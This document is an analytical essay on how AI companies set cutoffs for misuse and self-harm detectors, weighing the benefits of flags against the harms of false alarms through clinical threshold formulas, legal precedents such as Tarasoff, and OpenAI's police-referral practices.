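Suppose that 100 people start such a project. Sixty would give up after one month, 30 after three months and ten after a year. The project takes two months with an unrestricted assistant and six months without one. Forty people finish if the assistant has no safeguards, and ten finish if it doesn't exist, so the assistant adds 30. These are the results of different safeguards:

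| Delay that safeguards add | People who finish | Reduction from safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| Half a month | 40 | 0 |
| Two months | 10 | 30 |
| Ten months | 10 | 30 |

A two-month delay is as good as perfect safeguards, even though a patient person can get past it. A half-month delay achieves nothing. A ten-month delay is no better than a two-month one, because the remaining ten people can finish without the assistant in six months. If a competitor's model let people finish in three months, all 40 would finish despite the safeguards.

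The model covers people who give up partway, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it doesn't cover those who never start. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They offer no data on how many blocked users switch to another system, and a company that sees only its own traffic can't easily find out.

Displacement also creates a coordination problem for companies. If each company assumes that the users it blocks will go to a rival, it will set B close to zero and loosen its safeguards, even though together the companies could stop many of those users.

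### Chilling

Harmless users may also stop asking legitimate questions. If each false alarm leads users to drop m other useful requests, and losing one is as bad as a false alarm, H becomes (1 + m) × H. With displacement for a share e of users, the full threshold is:

(1 + m) × H / ((1 + r) × (1 − e) × B + (1 + m) × H)

In the deterrence example, with r = 0.53, this gives:

| Reactions included | Effective B/H | Treatment threshold |
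|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10% |
| Deterrence | 13.8 | 6.8% |
| Deterrence and 40% displacement | 8.3 | 10.8% |
| Deterrence and one dropped request per false alarm | 6.9 | 12.7% |
| All three | 4.1 | 19.5% |

Each extra flag in that example had an 8% chance of being right if users don't change their behavior, so the lower cutoff is worthwhile only in the second row. Users' reactions can raise or lower the threshold, and a company that considers only deterrence will set its cutoff too low.

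Chilling is easy to overlook because it reduces the number of false alarms. Kaplow shows that stricter standards of evidence can lead to more mistaken findings of liability, since people who had avoided a harmless activity take it up again. Suppose users ask 10,000 harmless biology questions and the classifier flags 2% of them, or 200. If the company raises the cutoff, the rate might fall to 1.5% while the number of questions doubles. False alarms would rise to 300, but users would be better off because they would get 9,900 more answers.

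In self-harm detection, the chilling effect falls on the people the detector is meant to help. Of the 513 young people in therapy surveyed in Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts. The most common reason was concern that the clinician wouldn't keep the disclosure confidential. Teenagers are generally more willing to confide in doctors who promise confidentiality, and adults who hide suicidal thoughts often fear that a therapist will have them hospitalized.

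This evidence is about clinicians, and comparable research on chatbot users is hard to find. Alerts could have a larger effect on chatbot users if people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who can intervene, or a smaller effect if users don't know about the alerts or forget them. The reasons people gave in the survey also don't show how many would have spoken up under different rules.

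A company can still work out how much chilling it could tolerate. Suppose that 600 users in distress write openly to a chatbot and that each gains 2 units of benefit from a careful answer, for a total of 1,200. The company then starts notifying a friend or relative of one user in ten. Each of those users gains 9 more units, which raises the average gain to 2.9. The notices do more good than harm only if at least 414 of the 600 still write openly, so the company could lose about 31% of them. It could lose fewer if the users who stop writing openly are the ones in most danger.

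The company might not notice such a loss, because its data would show fewer messages about suicide whether users felt better or had learned to keep quiet. An anonymous survey of users could help distinguish the two. Responses with no consequences outside the conversation, such as a helpline banner, should discourage disclosure the least, and optional schemes such as Trusted Contact should discourage it less than compulsory ones. The survey of young people also gives some reason for optimism, since those who had a better relationship with their clinician were more likely to have disclosed suicidal thoughts.

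### Patients who react

Doctors could reply that patients react too. The young people in the survey hid symptoms from clinicians, and some patients exaggerate pain to get opioids. Antibiotics become less effective as more people take them, because resistant bacteria survive and spread.

Antibiotic resistance fits the clinical formula fairly well. If each course does 1 unit of harm to future patients, whether or not the person taking it is ill, B falls from 9 to 8 and H rises from 1 to 2, which raises the treatment threshold from 10% to 20%. Doctors can estimate this harm once and apply the estimate to many patients, because resistance usually builds up slowly and bacteria respond to the drug, not to the rule for prescribing it.

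Drug seeking is much closer to AI misuse, and the clinical formula has the same weakness there because it assumes that behavior is fixed. A patient who learns what a doctor looks for can make the evidence less reliable. Doctors deal with this partly by checking the patient's earlier prescriptions, which means judging the person rather than a single visit. These cases show that medicine and AI differ only in degree.

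The formula H / (B + H) still holds for a single decision when behavior is fixed. Once a request has arrived, its author either intends harm or doesn't, and the company's choice can't change that. If the choice also has no effect on what this user or anyone else does later, the company should act whenever the probability of harm is above the threshold. A helpline banner comes close to meeting this condition, but a published rule for bans or police reports doesn't, because people will plan around it.

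To set such a rule, a company needs to measure how users' behavior changes with the cutoff. It could randomly assign users to two cutoffs and compare how often each group tries again, rewords a request or leaves. This would capture how users react to being flagged themselves, but it would miss most of the deterrence and chilling that come from news reports and word of mouth, because those reach both groups.

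## Whose harms and benefits should the cutoff weigh?

In the clinical model, the possible benefits and harms fall on the same patient, so the doctor can use that patient's own treatment threshold. *The continuous net benefit* notes that the best threshold differs from one patient to the next. With a misuse detector, the benefits and harms fall on different people. A false alarm harms the user whom the company blocks, bans or reports, while a correct flag protects strangers who may never have used the product.

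The company can't let each user choose a threshold for misuse, because an attacker would choose 100%. It has to decide how heavily a loss to one person counts against a gain to another. Let w be the weight it gives to harm that it inflicts on an innocent person, compared with equal harm that it fails to prevent. The treatment threshold becomes:

w × H / (B + w × H)

If B is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is 10% when w is 1, 25% when w is 3, and 50% when w is 9. Two people who choose different values of w can therefore disagree about whether to act even if they agree on every fact of a case, and more data on the classifier would not settle their disagreement.

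### Adding up harms or limiting them

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight, which sets w at 1. A good argument for this is that anyone the company might wrongly report might also be a victim. Suppose that a policy of reporting users to the police covers 100 million people, prevents ten deaths a year and sends officers to 10,000 innocent people. If everyone faces the same risks, each person has a 1 in 10 million chance of being saved and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken visit. Anyone who considers their own death more than 1,000 times as bad as such a visit should favor the policy out of self-interest, much as a patient accepts a drug despite its side effects.

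But people don't face the same risks. A crime novelist whose drafts trigger false alarms 50 times as often as average has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit each year and gets no extra protection. The policy is worthwhile for the novelist only if death is more than 50,000 times as bad as a visit. If death is 10,000 times as bad, the policy leaves the average person better off but the novelist worse off.

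An alternative is to limit what the company may do to one person for the sake of others. It could, for example, refuse to call the police about anyone who is less than 10% likely to be planning an attack. Suppose that an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken visits and that a call stops one planned attack in ten, so B is 1,000 times H. Simple addition gives a threshold of about 0.1%. These invented figures show what the company gives up by stopping earlier:

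| Call the police above | Innocent people visited | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 88 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 1,058 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 11,028 | 9.2 |

Stopping at 10% spares 10,940 innocent people and allows six more attacks, or one for roughly every 1,800 people spared. The victims of those attacks didn't agree to the limit either, so it needs a defense. One defense is that the company would be sending the police to people who have given it little reason to, whereas the attacker commits the attack. Another is that B is the least certain number in the calculation, so someone who would add up harms if the estimates were good might still want a limit. If a call stops one planned attack in 1,000 instead of one in ten, B falls to 10 and simply adding up harms gives a threshold of 9%, almost the same as the limit.

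Another objection to simple addition is that no number of trivial losses can outweigh a grave one. On this view, the company would have to refuse every request that had any chance of contributing to a death, because no wrong refusal is nearly as bad as a death. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to let small harms add up even if the company puts a limit on large ones.

### When a patient endangers someone else

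Medicine has the same problem when a patient threatens another person. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist there that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality.

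The majority accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly, but thought the lives that might be saved justified some unnecessary warnings. That weighs B/H in a case where the patient bears the harm and someone else gets the benefit. A dissenting judge argued that the duty would discourage patients from confiding in therapists and lead therapists to commit more of them. In 1983 a federal appeals court extended the duty, holding that a hospital should have looked up a dangerous patient's earlier records and that warning the likely victim wasn't enough.

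Involuntary commitment does far more harm to someone who isn't dangerous than a warning does, and American law requires more evidence for it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. The Court reasoned that the individual shouldn't share the risk of error equally with society when the possible injury to the individual is much greater. Courts don't put a number on the standard, but if it means a 75% probability, a wrongful confinement counts as three times as bad as a failure to confine.

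The 75% is the probability that the person is mentally ill and dangerous, not the probability that they will commit violence. If "dangerous" means a 10% chance of seriously hurting someone within a year, a person who just meets the standard might have only a 7.5% chance of doing so. A company that applied the 75% figure to the chance of an attack would therefore require a much higher probability of violence than the courts do. Commitment also differs from misuse detection because the confined person may benefit from treatment, so some of B goes to the person who bears H.

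### When OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026, it wrote that it does notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of such harm. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 came between the two statements, although OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria. The April post came days after Sam Altman apologized to the town, but it doesn't mention the shooting, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out.

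About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the shooter's conversations in 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their higher threshold. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson described the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others," which is nearly the wording of the 2026 rule. O'Leary's letter says OpenAI would report the same account today, so a threshold can move while its wording stays almost the same.

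"Credible" is roughly a requirement about probability, and "imminent" is about whether there is time to learn more before acting. If an attack is months away, the company can watch for better evidence, just as a doctor can ask a patient to come back next week. But OpenAI banned the account, so it could no longer watch activity there, and then it missed the second account. An imminence requirement makes much less sense once the company has given up the chance to gather more evidence.

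*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for reporting a user without a request from the police. It treats conversations with an AI as private by default and borrows exceptions from American law on therapists, health records and private messages. A report must involve serious harm to life or physical safety, rest on facts in the conversation and come after human review. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. A user who names no date or target can still be reported if they show an intent to attack, a realistic ability to do so and concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon.

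These conditions affect the quantities in the threshold formula, though they aren't probabilities themselves. Cheon and colleagues note that a report about an imminent danger to an identifiable target is more likely to prevent harm, which raises B, and less likely to rest on speculation, which raises p. Both p and B may be high for someone who has bought a gun and scouted a building but hasn't said when they will attack. A strict rule on timing would give the wrong answer in that case, so the exception seems right.

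A mistaken report can do much more harm than an awkward visit. Cheon and colleagues recount that in September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues want a judge to review any attempt to use a reported conversation to punish the user for what it contains. Such a rule would lower H, the harm of a mistaken report, so the threshold formula would justify reporting more people.

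For less certain cases, they recommend steps that involve only the user, such as warnings and account restrictions. OpenAI plans similar steps. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

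The law is unsettled on whether a company has a duty like a therapist's. No court has applied the duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing it has no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals may show the chatbot behaved well, but they also suggest the company had a lot of evidence about one person.

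A therapist's duty to warn would be hard to apply unchanged to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a company screens hundreds of millions of strangers by text. The same rule could produce very few mistaken warnings in a clinic but thousands at a company.

### One cutoff, two groups

Some groups may bear more of the false alarms than others, even if the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated for everyone. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people contain different numbers of higher-risk members, and that a company acts on anyone with a risk above 10%:

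| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 2% risk | 900 | 600 |
| People with a 20% risk | 100 | 400 |
| True cases | 38 | 92 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

A flag indicates the same risk in both groups, but an innocent member of group 2 is about four times as likely to be flagged. The company could equalize the false-positive rates by not flagging about three-quarters of the higher-risk people in group 2. That would prevent 245 false alarms but miss 61 more true cases, a net loss of about 305 units if the benefit of catching a true case (B) is 9 and the harm of a false alarm (H) is 1.

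Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, studied this problem in health care. They used American insurance records to predict which patients aged 40 to 75 would have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary heart disease, within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins, and guidelines suggest thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. In an ordinary model trained on all the patients, sensitivity and the false-positive rate were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group.

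The researchers then tried several ways of making the model fairer, including separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and training that focused on the group with the worst results. Once they had adjusted the cutoffs for miscalibration, none of these gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model. Strong penalties for unequal error rates reduced net benefit for every racial and ethnic group, mostly because they made the predicted risks inaccurate. Mild penalties did little damage and improved calibration, because the ordinary model slightly overestimated risk.

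Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a model that predicts well and is calibrated in every group, and then choose the threshold based on the benefits and harms. If these are the same for everyone, the same threshold is best for every group. This result assumes that the outcome data are equally accurate for all groups and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. They also warn that a calibrated model can still be unfair if it predicts poorly for some people.

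This conclusion doesn't carry over to misuse detection, because it depends on the patients being the ones who benefit. If the table describes a disease, the 61 extra missed cases are sick members of group 2, so equal error rates hurt the group they are supposed to help. If it describes planned attacks, the 245 people spared are innocent members of group 2, and the extra missed cases harm possible victims, who could belong to any group. A single threshold may still give the best total outcome, but nobody can defend it to members of group 2 by saying that they get more treatment in return.

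*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests comparing net benefit across groups and improving it for the worst-off group. This works well for a self-harm detector, where users get most of the benefit. If reviewers can't read every flag, the company could prioritize flags from the groups the system currently helps least. For a misuse detector, the company would have to count the harms to each group separately from the benefits to strangers, or it would credit a group with protection that goes to other people.

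Poor calibration within a group is a simpler problem, because it makes the company act on the wrong people even by its own standard. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening. When a model ignores race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening expected to benefit them, while about 9% of white patients get one that does more harm than good. Including race and ethnicity in the model corrects these errors.

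Suppose a threat detector's scores are twice as high as they should be for people who write in a dialect that was rare in its training data. With a cutoff of 0.10, someone in this group who scores right at the cutoff has a 5% chance of being a true case, so the company accepts 19 false alarms for each correct flag there, compared with nine for everyone else. The company could recalibrate the scores separately for each language or dialect. Recalibrating by race or religion is harder, because the company usually doesn't know them and many users wouldn't want it to. Recalibration fails if the labels are biased. If reviewers are quicker to see a threat in slang they don't know, a detector with the same bias will look well calibrated when checked against their verdicts.

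### Giving people back a choice

Users can set their own threshold when they bear both the harm and the benefit. With Trusted Contact, the user decides only whether anyone should be told about a crisis. A company could offer finer settings, since one person might want a friend alerted whenever they talk about dying and another only when they are in immediate danger. A user in crisis may want to turn the alerts off. The company could keep the setting they chose when well, much as a doctor follows an advance instruction, but it would have to explain this when they sign up.

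The same reasoning supports OpenAI's 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, which the company adopted to respect users' privacy. No one else's safety is at stake, so there is much less reason to override what the user wants. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies direct such cases to crisis support or emergency services.

Verified access for professionals differs from an individual threshold because it only changes the company's estimates of p and H. A security researcher who proves who they are doesn't choose how much risk other people should bear. Much of H, the harm of a wrong refusal, falls on other people, because blocking someone who is fixing a software flaw leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. A company will miss these losses if it asks only how annoyed the blocked user was. Verification also favors people with an employer and accepted documents,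 so an independent researcher or a student with the same good intentions may face the stricter cutoff.

Age settings let someone other than the user choose the cutoff. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withhold practical details about weapons from users it predicts are under 18. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that this applies even if the question "appears harmless." Under the threshold formula, a stricter rule for teenagers makes sense if they are more likely to be planning violence, if blocking them prevents more harm, or if they lose less from a refusal. It is plausible that most teenagers lose less, but not those who hunt with their families.

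Age prediction adds errors of its own. If 10% of users are under 18, and the predictor recognizes 90% of them and 95% of adults, a third of the people it treats as teenagers are adults. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also limiting details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A historian of terrorism therefore gets the same answer as a teenager who admires the attackers. This may be sensible if OpenAI can't tell the two apart, but verification could help it do so.

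### Who should set the ratio?

When a decision mainly affects the user, the user should set the ratio, with a sensible default for people who never look at the settings. For misuse, users can best describe the harm of a false alarm, but they can't speak for the strangers at risk. Clinicians can estimate how likely a person is to act and how much an intervention would help, and OpenAI uses mental health and behavioral experts in this way for difficult cases. But their training gives them no special authority to decide how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one attack.

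The company has the data and can change a cutoff within hours, so it will always make the detailed decisions. But it is poorly placed to choose the ratio alone, because its costs from lawsuits and lost customers match neither B nor H. A legislature or regulator can at least hear from both the people who might be reported and the people who might be attacked. Lawmakers already set a threshold for therapists, though in words such as "serious" and "imminent" instead of numbers. However, lawmakers act slowly, and a government might want more reports than its citizens do.

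It seems best to divide responsibility for setting cutoffs according to how much harm each action can do. Lawmakers should set minimum conditions for reports to the police, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty, and let companies choose the cutoffs for refusals and banners. Cheon and colleagues propose a similar division, in which companies publish their criteria, supervisory authorities give guidance and legislatures control how prosecutors use reported conversations.

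Outsiders currently have little information to judge by. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the companies disclosed which facts lead to a report, required an identifiable target or promised to tell users afterward. Only OpenAI limited reports to imminent physical danger and stated that people make the decision. That limit is uncertain because OpenAI's privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect property, and the company doesn't explain which document takes precedence.

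The one number OpenAI has released is that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year. If the two periods are comparable, the company now starts far more of these disclosures than the authorities do. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

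The count would be more informative if OpenAI also published the ratio of mistaken to correct referrals it was willing to accept. Suppose it announced that it would accept up to nine mistaken referrals for each correct one. Every referral should then have at least a 10% chance of being right, so about 20 or more of the 200 should involve a real danger. If investigators found only three, either the company's estimates would be too high or it would be using a lower threshold than it claimed. The check would be rough, because the police can't always tell whether they prevented an attack.

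Publishing the ratio is also safer than publishing the facts that trigger a report, which Cheon and colleagues want companies to do. Someone who knows that naming a target can contribute to a report can avoid naming one, but knowing that the company accepts nine mistaken referrals for each correct one doesn't help anyone hide. Users would still need to know something about the triggering facts to understand what could get them reported. An agreed ratio would also help inside the company. If OpenAI had had one in 2025, the employees who wanted to call the police and the leaders who declined could have argued about how likely an attack was without also debating how many mistaken calls were worth making to prevent one.
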